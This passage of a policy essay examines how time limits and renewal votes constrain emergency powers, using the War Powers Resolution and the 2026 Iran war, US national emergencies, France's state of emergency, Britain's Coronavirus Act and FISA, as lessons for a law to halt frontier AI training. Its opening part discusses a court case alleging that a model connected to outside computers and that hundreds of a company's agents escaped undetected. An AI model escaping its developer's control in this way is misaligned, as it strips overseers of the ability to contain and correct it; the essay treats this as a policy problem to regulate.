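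The agency then needs a plausible claim about this model. Logs of the model's connections to outside computers would be enough. A general argument that advanced AI is dangerous probably should not be, because it would justify halting every training run in the world forever. The link test similarly limits the order to this run and any copies of the model, and doesn't support stopping a rival's run unless the rival's model has the same flaw.

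The company will argue that losing a six-month lead over its competitors is irreparable harm. The loss is real and a court should take it into account, but the company can recover from it, whereas nobody may be able to recall a model that has spread to thousands of computers.

Urgency depends on when the harm could occur. By the reasoning in the pulp mills case, training is like construction and deployment is like operation, so the company could finish the model at its own risk and the court could bar its release later. That reasoning works well for a model that can do nothing until someone deploys it, but poorly for one that can act during training or testing. The nonprofits allege in their complaint that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped in July and that the company did not find out until days later.

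If the request passes all five tests, the court could borrow from the ITLOS cases. It could stop the run but let the company save the model's state and keep running its existing services, as the chamber let Ghana keep its existing wells. There is less reason to let the run continue, because a saved model does not decay when left idle, as Ghana's equipment might have. The company would have to preserve every log. Experts acceptable to both sides would have a fixed time to find out how the model got out and whether the company has closed that route.

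Finding those experts may be the hardest part. Singapore and Malaysia needed people who understood tides and sediment, and could hire them from countries with no stake in the strait. Many of the people who understand frontier training work for the company under investigation or for one of its rivals.

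## Do time limits bind the executive? The War Powers Resolution from 1973 to 2026

Poland, the European Union and the Trump administration all obeyed a fixed time limit, but each had another legal power to use when the limit expired. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973 in reaction to the Vietnam War, gives a president 60 days to fight a war that Congress has not authorized. It is a harder test of time limits because a president who wants to keep fighting usually has no other statute to rely on.

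The deadline limits a war rather than a restriction on companies, so the comparison with a halt to AI training is indirect. But in both cases the basic problem is that the official who has to stop is the one who wants to continue.

### How the clock works

Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, explains how the main provisions fit together:

1. **Report.** The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation "where imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by the circumstances".
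2. **Sixty days.** The president must stop using those forces within 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation. The period starts when the president submits the report or should have submitted it, whichever is earlier, so a president who takes the full 48 hours gets 62 days.
3. **Thirty more days.** The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need them to leave safely. The extension is for getting out, so a president who claims it is promising to withdraw.
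4. **Concurrent resolution.** The two houses can order the forces out at any time by passing a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature.

The first three steps make a war lapse if Congress does nothing. The fourth lets a simple majority of each house end it sooner.

In *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 deportation case, the Supreme Court took away most of the fourth step's legal force. A statute had let either house of Congress cancel an official's decision to allow an immigrant to stay, and the House of Representatives had used it against Jagdish Chadha. The court ruled that Congress can change someone's legal position only by passing a bill and sending it to the president. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president, so most lawyers now think it cannot legally end a war.

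Congress responded by creating a fast procedure in the Senate for joint resolutions, which do go to the president. A president who wants the war will veto one, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If everyone votes, the president and 34 senators can therefore keep a war going even when the other 66 senators and the entire House want it to end. Congress now needs two-thirds to stop a war, even though the Constitution requires a majority's approval to start one. Brian Finucane and Tess Bridgeman, two former State Department lawyers, call this an inversion of the Constitution in Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*.

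This made the automatic clock much more important, since it requires no vote and the president cannot veto it. But the resolution does not define "hostilities" or specify who decides whether the clock is running. The president writes the report that starts it. Some deployments require a report without starting the clock, so presidents usually describe their reports as "consistent with" the resolution without citing the provision that applies.

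Presidents have mostly accepted that Congress may set a limit. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, agreed in 1980 that Congress could generally impose the 60-day limit. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it was not challenging the resolution's constitutionality. Administrations have instead argued that the deadline did not apply to them.

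### Deciding that the fighting is not "hostilities"

The House committee that worked on the resolution chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because it was broader, and wanted it to cover "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired". In 1975 the State Department told Congress that it took the word to mean American units actively exchanging fire with an enemy. The committee's definition appears only in its report, so later administrations could choose the narrower one.

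In March 2011 the United States joined a NATO bombing campaign in Libya. When the 60 days ran out, the Obama administration argued that the American role no longer amounted to hostilities because the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the conflict was unlikely to escalate, and the military means were modest.

This theory has some merit. Congress passed the resolution after losing control of a ground war that killed more than 58,000 Americans, and an air campaign against an enemy that could barely shoot back did not carry the same risk. But American aircraft were still attacking air defenses, and drones were still firing missiles at other targets. The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed with the theory, as did the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which was chaired by a member of Obama's party and approved a text stating that the operations were hostilities. The campaign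 nevertheless continued until the end of October.

The second Trump administration took the argument further in November 2025. For two months it had been bombing boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accused of carrying drugs. An official told the Washington Post that these were not hostilities, because the strikes came mostly from drones and the boats' crews were too far away to endanger Americans. Finucane and Bridgeman reply that the administration had reported the same kind of strike to Congress in September, and that only hostilities could have required that report. The theory also has the odd result that a president with better long-range weapons may use them for longer without Congress's approval.

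### Treating one conflict as many

Another method is to accept that there were hostilities but say they have ended. In 1987 and 1988 the US Navy protected Kuwaiti oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and repeatedly fought Iranian forces. The Reagan administration reported the clashes to Congress separately over at least ten months, sometimes adding that it considered the matter closed. Finucane calls this "salami slicing". It gave each new clash its own 60-day limit.

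Describing clashes as separate events can be fair. If the navy answers one attack and goes back to routine patrols, there is nothing left to withdraw from, and the next attack may have a different cause. But the government treated the clashes as separate only when dealing with Congress. When Iran sued at the International Court of Justice over American strikes on its oil platforms, American lawyers treated them as one conflict, defending the strikes as a response to a "recurring pattern of attacks".

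In 2014, Barack Obama filed reports every few days at the start of the campaign against the Islamic State. Joe Biden's administration used the same reasoning for several years of strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria.

### Finding approval in other votes

In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. In late April the House rejected a declaration of war, rejected a withdrawal, and split 213 to 213 on authorizing the air strikes. A default should apply when neither side can get a majority, and under the resolution's default the bombing should have ended in late May.

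But in May Congress voted extra money for the operation, and the Justice Department later concluded that this had authorized it to continue. Its argument was reasonable, because a majority that wanted the bombing to stop would hardly have paid for more of it. However, the resolution expressly forbids reading authorization into a spending law that does not mention it. According to Anderson, the executive branch answers that one Congress cannot dictate how a later one expresses its will.

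Legislators also find it very hard to refuse money for troops who are already fighting, so a vote for the money is weak evidence that they support the war. Anderson recommends that spending bills explicitly state that they do not authorize any military operation. Some House members sued over Kosovo, but the courts dismissed the case because the members had not suffered a personal injury that would entitle them to sue.

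Congress once passed a law declaring that the Resolution's clock had started. Hostile fire had killed US Marines in Lebanon in August 1983, yet the Reagan administration seemed to deny that they were in hostilities. Reagan signed the law, which in return authorized the mission for another 18 months.

### The Iran war and the first deadline

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. President Trump reported this to Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the Resolution's deadline. In Executive Functions' *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, calls the war the largest without congressional authorization since Korea.

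Trump ordered a two-week ceasefire on 7 April and later extended it. On 13 April the navy began blockading Iranian ports. Six days later an American destroyer fired into an Iranian ship's engine room, and Marines then seized the ship. Just before the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that a ceasefire could pause or stop the resolution's clock (PBS News, *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*, 2026). Katherine Yon Ebright of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that nothing in the resolution's "text or design" supported that claim (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026).

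On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated". The same day he told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war." Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) described the letter's effect as resetting the clock. Trump did not claim the 30-day extension, which would have committed him to withdrawing forces.

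Three days later the administration sent ships, aircraft and 15,000 service members to help commercial vessels through the Strait of Hormuz. American forces shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six speedboats. The top US general said on 5 May that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire, but that the attacks were still "below the threshold" of major combat. Trump suspended the operation on 6 May. In early June government inspectors began a legally required review, acknowledging that the war had lasted more than 60 days (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026, *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*). Administration officials still said that hostilities were over.

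A few Republicans would have preferred to authorize a limited war. Senator Lisa Murkowski drafted an authorization that allowed some use of force but required measures of success and conditions for leaving. Senate leaders refused to consider it under the War Powers Resolution's fast procedure, which guarantees a vote, because that procedure covers only authorizations introduced at least 30 days before the deadline. Most of her colleagues had not begun to worry about the deadline by then.

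### From the June vote to December

On 17 June Trump signed a memorandum with Iran that was meant to make the ceasefire last. On 23 June the Senate adopted a concurrent resolution, which the House had already passed, directing him to end the war. Congress had passed joint resolutions of this kind before, such as one on Yemen that Trump vetoed in 2019, but never a concurrent one (DeCamp, 2026, *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*). If the Supreme Court had upheld the legislative veto in *Chadha*, this vote would have legally obliged Trump to withdraw. The White House said it had "no significance" (ABC News, 2026, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*).

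The next day the Senate rejected a joint resolution, which could have become binding. Trump had just complained angrily to Republican senators about the first vote, and two of them changed sides. They said they wanted to give the negotiations with Iran more room, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026).

The ceasefire did not last, and the United States resumed its strikes on 7 July after Iran attacked commercial ships. Trump notified Congress in a letter dated 10 July and reinstated the blockade on 13 July. His administration regarded the letter as starting another 60-day period, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). Later that month the House passed a second resolution to end the war and the Senate rejected a similar one, as Newsday's *House again OKs resolution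 seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reports.

The second 60 days ran out around 8 September. Congress had not authorized the war, Trump had not withdrawn, and the fighting continued. A week later the House voted for a third time to end the war. Newsday's *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026) describes nearly seven months of intermittent missile strikes, and mentions no extension or new legal argument from the administration. The deadline seems to have passed with much less attention than the one in May. Even with the extra 30 days, the period would have ended in early October.

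On 24 September the Senate fell just short of advancing another resolution, with four Republicans in favor, as CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reports. Republicans then suffered sweeping defeats in the 3 November midterm elections, largely because of the war. On 19 November, in its first major vote on the war since the elections, the Senate voted 51 to 48 to reject a resolution that the House had passed. Only three Republicans supported it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*.

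| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Votes to end the war | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | 213 | 214 |
| 30 April | Senate | 47 | 50 |
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 |
| 15 September | House | 220 | 204 |
| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 |

None of these votes came close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto. On 15 September, 220 of the 424 House members who voted supported the resolution, 63 fewer than the 283 needed for an override.

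In early November the United States extended its blockade to disrupt Iran's transport by land, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. In early December Iran was still repeating its demands for ending the war, CBS News reported. By 5 December the war had lasted 280 days. If the clock never stopped, the war was 218 days past the deadline. By the administration's July reading, it was almost three months past, unless the administration has since treated a later pause in the fighting as another end to hostilities.

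### Whether the administration's argument was a serious one

Finucane and Bridgeman think that Trump's letter of 1 May fails under any definition of hostilities. If hostilities include a tense confrontation without shooting, they clearly continued after 7 April. If the term requires an exchange of fire, the navy's attack on the Iranian ship and the later fighting in the strait should be enough. A blockade is also itself an act of war, as both the Supreme Court and the Defense Department have long recognized.

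Goldsmith also thinks the letter was wrong, but finds it less of a break with the past. He would have accepted that the clock had stopped if the ceasefire had been a real peace followed by a withdrawal. Government lawyers could also point out that Reagan had already divided one conflict into many, and that after the fighting nominally stopped on 7 April there was much less of it than in the Libyan campaign, which Obama's lawyers said did not amount to hostilities. Goldsmith thinks the argument fails because the resolution also applies when hostilities are clearly imminent, and Trump was blockading ports, adding forces and threatening to destroy every power plant in Iran. Earlier presidents who wanted to restart the clock also filed a separate report on each clash, which Trump had not done.

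He did file one in July, which slightly strengthens his case for the second period. But *The War Clock Never Stopped*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), points out that in April the State Department's legal adviser had described an "ongoing" conflict with Iran going back at least to June 2025. That description helped justify the February attack as part of an existing war. As in the tanker dispute, the government needed the fighting to count as one long conflict for one legal purpose and as several short ones for another.

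The critics have the stronger argument. If the administration were right, a president could restart the 60-day clock by calling a ceasefire and then ending it, so the limit would constrain presidents very little.

### What the deadline still did

Anderson accepts that the 60-day limit is not the firm deadline Congress may have intended, but thinks the resolution still affects how presidents behave. They adjust their legal arguments and their operations to appear to comply, because open defiance could hurt them in court and in Congress. In May 2026, for example, Hegseth described the mission in the Strait of Hormuz as separate, temporary and defensive. Earlier administrations had used each of these descriptions to argue that the limit did not apply.

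The amount of fighting this prevented is hard to estimate. American forces fought less between May and July than in March, which fits Anderson's account. But the ceasefire began more than three weeks before the deadline, and Trump had other reasons for it, including negotiations and the price of oil. The best-known cases are also a biased sample. A president who ends an operation on day 40 to avoid a dispute with Congress leaves no strained legal opinion behind, so the wars that the time limit shortened are hard to count.

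Courts have never enforced the 60-day limit, and Goldsmith expects that to continue. Anderson thinks a ruling is unlikely but possible. Soldiers sent to the war could probably show that it injured them personally, but they might fear for their careers if they sued. States might sue over the tuition that their universities must refund when students leave for military service. Several judges have suggested that they might intervene if a president clearly defied the will of Congress. The June resolution is the closest Congress has come to creating such a case, but the Senate reversed itself a day later, so the government can argue that Congress has not made up its mind.

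Congress has more leverage over funding, at least in principle. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of the war at more than $38 billion by 1 August. In May the administration was expected to ask for nearly $100 billion in extra funding, which could need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Presidents also find it hard to veto the annual defense bill, so a majority could attach limits to it without needing the two-thirds required to override a veto. Anderson thinks the missed deadline gives members of the president's party a neutral reason to support such limits.

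The 60-day limit may have influenced at least one vote. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, switched sides on 30 April and cited the limit as her reason. She was up for re-election during an unpopular war, so she might have switched anyway, but the deadline let her present her vote as a defense of the law rather than an attack on her party's president.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that such laws do much. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little to control a modern president through statutes. In their view, presidents are restrained by politics, especially elections and public opinion, because a president whom the public distrusts can get little done.

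The Iran war supports the first half of their claim better than the second. The statute did not end the war, but neither did a heavy election defeat, and 16 days after that defeat almost every Republican senator voted to let Trump continue. Politics may take longer to work. The members elected in November take their seats in January 2027, and they may insist on conditions when the administration asks for money. But a restraint that takes a year to work is too slow to enforce a 60-day limit. The evidence best fits Goldsmith's view that politics is the only real constraint on the war, and that the law adds to it by forcing votes and giving critics a deadline to point to.

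### What the law on an AI halt would need

An unlawful AI halt should be easier to end than an unlawful war. Troops stay in the field until the president recalls them, even if others think the deadline has passed. A halted company could resume training the day after the limit expired, and the agency would then have to persuade a court to punish it. A time limit on a halt is therefore considerably more promising than the record of the War Powers Resolution suggests, provided everyone can tell when the limit has expired.

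Whether a time limit binds the executive depends first on how the law defines the event that starts the clock. The definition should refer to something outsiders can check, such as any order or threat of a penalty that prevents a company from continuing a training run at full speed. If the limit applied only during an "emergency", the agency could announce on day 60 that the emergency was over and that it was merely supervising the company's return to work. A company allowed to use only a tenth of its chips during that supervision would still be mostly halted.

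In 2021, Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders tried to fix the same weakness in the War Powers Resolution. Their National Security Powers Act, which Congress did not pass, would have defined hostilities as any use of lethal or potentially lethal force, even if remote or intermittent. That definition would have covered Libya, the boat strikes and the tanker war.

Someone outside the agency should also decide when the clock starts. A court official could publish the start and end dates on the day an order takes effect. If the agency disagreed, it would have to go to court while the clock kept running. Under the War Powers Resolution, the president's critics have to bring the challenge, and Trump's letter of 1 May took effect in practice because nobody had the authority to reject it.

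A fixed cap would have to count all the days of a halt together, which also prevents resets. Suppose the War Powers Resolution allowed 60 days of hostilities in any 12 months. Trump would have used 38 of them by the ceasefire of 7 April, even if it really had ended the fighting. The strikes that began on 7 July would have used up the remaining 22 by 29 July, almost six weeks before the date his administration's reading produced.

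Under a cumulative count, a country might use up its days on a minor danger and have none left for a serious one, although the legislature could vote to allow more. The law would also have to specify whether days are counted by model version, by company or by danger. If each version of a model had its own count, the agency could halt every new version for another 60 days. If each company had one count, an agency that had used its days on one model could not stop a more dangerous one from the same developer. It is probably better to count by the danger that the agency names in its order, and to have a court decide whether a second order concerns a new danger.

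Unlike the War Powers Resolution, an AI halt would have an obvious plaintiff. A halted company would lose money every day, so it could easily show an injury, and the law could require a court to rule on the end date within a week. Some companies might still not sue because they need export licenses or government contracts, much as a soldier who hopes for promotion might stay quiet. Customers who lose access to a service might also have a claim, and the law could make it easier for them to bring one.

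Congress could also write an automatic funding cut-off into the law from the start, as the 2021 bill would have done for unauthorized wars. Under *Chadha*, a president can veto a funding ban that Congress passes during a war, but not one already in force. A cut-off should also be easier to carry out for an AI halt than for a war. Politicians hate to cut off money for soldiers under fire, but few voters would object if an agency had no budget to enforce an expired order.

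Kosovo suggests another clause, stating that funding the agency never counts as a vote to renew a halt. The law should also guarantee that a renewal vote is available up to the last day. Murkowski missed the deadline for a fast vote because she waited to see how the war went, and members of an assembly who are unsure about a halt are likely to wait too.

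## Do repeated renewals become routine?

A clear expiry date is of little use if those voting on renewal always approve it. Defenders of renewal dates think the dates force a government to justify a measure again, with better information than it had at the start. Critics think the dates matter mostly when a harsh measure is first adopted, because they persuade doubters to accept it, and that later legislatures extend it without looking closely.

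### Whether an expiry date wins votes

Jacob Gersen, a law professor, has explained that legislators might like temporary laws because supporters can leave some of the bargaining for each renewal, whereas a permanent law requires all of it at once. People tend to give less weight to future effort, so a temporary law seems like less work today. Gersen does not see this as purely a trick, because a temporary law also gives legislators a chance to correct mistakes they made in a hurry.

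In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested whether expiry dates make people more likely to support a bill. In fall 2019 they recruited 1,639 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about one invented bill, meant either to reduce drug overdoses or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor and disabled Americans. The bill was liberal, neutral or conservative. For overdoses, the liberal version legalized supervised places to take drugs, and the conservative one raised the penalties for possession. Some bills had no end date, some would expire after five years unless Congress renewed them, and some would expire unless the health department certified that they had worked. There were 18 versions, each read by about 91 people.

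On average, an end date made no difference to participants' support, which they rated from 1 to 7. The estimated change was −0.003 points when Congress would decide on renewal and +0.056 points when the health department would. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.112, so the true average effect is unlikely to be much more than a quarter of a point.

Liberals supported conservative bills more when the bills had an end date. Their average support rose from 2.70 without one to 3.25 with renewal by Congress and 3.33 with certification. Conservatives' support for liberal bills did not rise, averaging 3.92 without an end date and 3.74 and 3.84 with one. This difference between the two groups is much less certain than the overall result, because each average comes from only 58 to 106 people. Underhill and Ayres had expected both groups to respond equally, and they did not correct for the number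 of tests they ran.

The participants were also ordinary adults, not legislators, who bargain over end dates and remember what happened to earlier ones. The bills concerned health policy in normal times, while most emergency restrictions pass when people are frightened. When a bill had an end date, conservatives thought it more likely than liberals did that Congress would keep the law even if it proved ineffective. This bears on the critics' case, because people may be unmoved by an expiry date if they expect Congress to ignore it.

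Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel studied a sample of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. Underhill and Ayres report that 13% of the bills with a time limit became law, against 5% of those without. But sponsors may add time limits mainly to bills that already have a good chance of passing. Using a statistical model, Fagan and Bilgel estimated that a time limit makes a bill about 60% more likely to pass, but they assumed from the outset that temporary laws are easier to pass. The claim that expiry dates make harsh measures easier to adopt is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

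Some temporary measures expire, while others last for decades. Bar-Siman-Tov's *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* reports that temporary laws grew from 3.49% of the legislation of the first Knesset, Israel's parliament, to 15.41% of that of the nineteenth, and that most of those he studied expired. Yet the Knesset has kept a state of emergency in force since 1948. One reason, according to Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* (2026), is that ending it would also end other rules that are valid only while it lasts. An AI halt could become just as hard to end if legislators let other safety rules depend on it.

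### Emergencies that the president renews alone

In 1973 a US Senate committee found four old national emergencies still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 (Little, History.com). Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and made new emergencies expire after a year by default. Even so, 31 were in effect in January 2019 (Fortune, 2019), and the number had reached 48 by the time The Preamble published *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

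The yearly limit has so little effect because the president can extend an emergency alone, by publishing a notice. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists every emergency declared since the Act, as of June 2026. The oldest, from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979, was then in its 47th year. Of the 33 declared up to 14 September 2001, presidents had formally ended 22 and were still renewing nine. Only two had lapsed, one after a president had already revoked its restrictions and the other when a newer emergency covered the same property.

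Another emergency, concerning Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. This seems to have changed nothing. So American emergencies do end, but almost always because a president ends them, which a president could do even if they had no time limit.

Congress was supposed to be the other check. The Act seems meant to require a vote on each emergency every six months, which would have meant more than 90 votes on the 1979 emergency alone. But neither chamber voted on ending any emergency until 2019, when President Trump declared one to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, calls this the first emergency under the Act that a president declared expressly to get around Congress in a policy dispute. Both chambers voted twice to end it, and Trump vetoed both resolutions,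 as presidents have been able to do since *Chadha*. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, with President Biden's signature.

The Act also fast-tracks resolutions to end an emergency, with deadlines counted in calendar days. In March 2025 the House majority adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for resolutions to end the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. As a result, the deadline for a vote did not arrive that year.

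Presidents are also declaring emergencies more often. They averaged about seven per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term, which Goitein calls a record.

The Act does not require a renewal vote, so this dismal record is weak evidence against such votes and better evidence against letting the person who holds a power decide whether to keep it.

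### France's six extensions

After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency. It let police search homes and officials confine people to their towns without a judge's permission. The emergency could last only 12 days unless parliament extended it. The National Assembly voted to extend it six times.

| Vote in the National Assembly | For | Against | Extended until |
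|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2015 | 551 | 6 | February 2016 |
| 16 February 2016 | 212 | 31 | May 2016 |
| 19 May 2016 | 46 | 20 | July 2016 |
| 20 July 2016 | 489 | 26 | January 2017 |
| 13 December 2016 | 288 | 32 | July 2017 |
| 6 July 2017 | 137 | 13 | November 2017 |

The turnout is more revealing than the margins. In May 2016, 46 votes were enough to keep the country under emergency rule. If the law had required a majority of all members, which is 289, four of the six extensions would have failed on the votes cast, one of them by a single vote. More supporters would presumably have turned up under such a rule, but each extension would then have needed at least 289 members to attend and vote for it.

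The French parliament did sometimes use renewals of the state of emergency to reconsider the powers it had granted. The Assembly's law committee collected figures on searches and house arrests, and in January 2016 its chairman said the measures had already produced most of their benefit. When parliament renewed the emergency in May, it dropped the power to search homes. On 14 July Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That night a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament restored the searches when it extended the emergency again.

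The emergency ended in November 2017, just after parliament had put several of its powers into an ordinary law. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, close places of worship and set up security perimeters. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, then postponed that date, and made the powers permanent in July 2021. Police now needed a judge's approval to search a home, so Johnson goes slightly too far in concluding that the emergency ended in form rather than in substance. But France clearly did not return to the law of October 2015.

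### Britain's six-monthly votes

The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 was meant to last two years, and every six months the House of Commons had to vote on whether its temporary provisions "should not yet expire". The government won the first vote, in September 2020, by 330 to 24, and the second, in March 2021, by 484 to 76. The third renewal, in October 2021, passed without a recorded vote. Most of what remained of the Act expired on schedule in March 2022.

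The House had allotted 90 minutes to the first of these debates. Molloy and colleagues found that debates on renewing British terrorism laws drew even less interest. In 2003 only four members of the House of Lords, one of them the minister, spoke on renewing a power to detain foreign suspects indefinitely. Parliament dropped that power in 2005, after the country's highest court ruled against it. Thirteen members of the Commons attended the first debate on renewing its replacement, which let ministers impose curfews and other restrictions on unconvicted suspects. A committee later spent 32 minutes on whether to keep a successor to that law for five more years.

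The coronavirus votes had two weaknesses. Members had to accept or reject all the temporary provisions together, so those who disliked the power to detain potentially infectious people could not vote against just that power. And the government had imposed the lockdowns under a 1984 public health law, so defeating the motion would not have ended them.

Even so, rebels in the governing party used the first vote to win a concession. They threatened to cause trouble, and the health secretary promised that, wherever possible, Parliament would vote on major national restrictions before they took effect. A renewal vote can give legislators bargaining power even when its result is not in doubt.

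### American surveillance powers

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 of its sections to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made most of them permanent and kept extending the rest. One of the temporary sections became the legal basis for a secret program that collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. In 2011 many members of the House voted to extend that section without seeing the classified document that described the program.

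In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked details of the program to the press. The following January an independent oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to an investigation. When the section came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then ended the bulk collection. Earlier deadlines had also given Congress an occasion to act, but most members had lacked the facts then. In March 2020 the section expired altogether, along with two others, because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on changes.

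The larger program under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has followed a similar course more slowly. The section lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, including messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. Congress passed it in 2008 and has renewed it three times.

| Renewal | House | Senate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
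| 2012 | 301–118 (72%) | 73–23 (76%) | 5 years |
| 2018 | 256–164 (61%) | 65–34 (66%) | 6 years |
| 2024 | 273–147 (65%) | 60–34 (64%) | 2 years |

The renewal votes were not routine by 2024, when a House amendment to require warrants for searching Americans' messages failed on a 212–212 tie. Under Ackerman's rising thresholds, the 2012 renewal would have met the required 60%, but the 2018 renewal would have fallen short of the required 70%.

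In 2026 Congress missed its April deadline to renew the FISA surveillance power and kept it in force until 12 June with short extensions. On 5 June the Senate failed to advance a renewal after seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026)). Those Republicans wanted changes to the power (Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026)). On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension and left for a recess (Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026)).

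The renewal was in trouble partly for reasons that had little to do with surveillance. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported that an uproar over Bill Pulte, Trump's choice for acting director of national intelligence, might sink the House vote. Opponents of his appointment had found that they could hold up a power the government badly wanted.

It was also unclear how much a lapse would stop, and CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) describes the debate. A special court approves the program for up to a year at a time, and an approval already in force can outlast the law that authorized it. A law on AI halts would need to state that every order ends when the power behind it does. Otherwise an agency could issue a one-year order on the last day of that power.

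### What the pandemic can show about cause

During the pandemic, nearly every government restricted daily life within a few weeks, and only some needed a legislature's approval to continue. This difference could help show the effect of renewal votes, but the larger cross-country studies do not seem to isolate it. Amanda Edgell and colleagues, for example, scored 144 countries on violations of democratic standards in 2020. They counted an emergency measure without a time limit as a violation, but combined it with other violations, such as restrictions on the press.

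Even a study that separated countries by their renewal rules would have trouble showing that the rules caused any difference in how long emergencies lasted. Countries that require renewal votes also tend to have stronger courts, freer newspapers and more competitive elections, any of which could shorten an emergency. Waves of infection also reached countries at different times, so a country might have lifted its restrictions early because it had fewer patients.

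Governments could also choose which law to use. Britain's existing Civil Contingencies Act requires Parliament to approve emergency regulations within seven days, and the regulations expire after 30 days. Ministers used other laws instead, as ministers in South Africa did. A study that classed Britain as a country without monthly renewals would measure the government's preference for other laws as well as the effect of the renewal rule.

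Comparing American states would remove some of these differences, but governors may still be able to choose which law to use. In Michigan, one statute required the legislature's approval to extend an emergency beyond 28 days. When the legislature refused in April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer kept the restrictions in place under a 1945 statute with no time limit, until the state's supreme court struck down that statute in October. The refusal showed the legislature's objection and led to a court case that the governor lost, but it would appear to have had no effect in a simple comparison of how long restrictions lasted.

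### What makes a review more than a formality

Molloy and colleagues argue that it is unfair to blame the sunset clause when a legislature renews a bad law, because the clause has done its job once it triggers a review. They want laws to specify who will conduct the review, what it will examine and when it is due. They also quote the legal scholar John Finn, who would judge sunset clauses by whether the debate produced better information and more careful decisions, not by the number of repeals. This is fair up to a point, since some measures deserve renewal, but if a legislature always renews, it is hard to tell whether its reviews are careful.

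Independent reports before the vote seem to help, though they are no guarantee. The British law whose renewal took 32 minutes already had an independent reviewer who reported every year. In the American phone records case, an independent report came before a real change, but a huge leak had already made the program a public scandal. The government's own reports are less useful. Britain's equality commission complained that the official two-monthly reports on the Coronavirus Act contained minimal detail and did not address the Act's effects on human rights.

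There is a better case that voting on each power separately keeps renewals from becoming routine, because legislators can reject a power they doubt without ending the whole emergency. In May 2016, French legislators could drop home searches and keep the rest of the emergency. British members had no such choice in the six-monthly votes, and most of those with doubts about particular powers probably voted yes.

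The opposition also needs the evidence in time to use it. Emily Berman, whom Molloy and colleagues cite, found that Congress repeatedly debated counterterrorism powers using incomplete and sometimes misleading information, partly because it had not asked for better. The 2011 vote on phone records was an extreme case because members had never heard of the program and so could not object to it.

Whether the government has a majority may affect renewal more than any of these factors. Canada's parliament set two of its 2001 terrorism powers, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning, to expire after five years. In 2007 the opposition parties, which together outnumbered the governing party, voted against renewing them. A later government with a majority brought them back in 2013. The number of seats each side held explains this sequence better than any reporting requirement does.

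All these judgments come from a few cases in which several things changed at once. The main reasons to require separate votes and early reports are that they take little effort and that their absence did visible damage in Britain and the United States.

### When the people under restriction are powerful

Nearly all these records concern powers that governments wanted to keep, and most of the people restricted had little power to oppose them. Foreigners under sanctions cannot vote in American elections, and terrorism suspects have few lobbyists. A halt to AI training would restrict some of the richest companies in the world, which could campaign against any legislator who voted to renew it. The danger may therefore be that legislators end a halt too easily.

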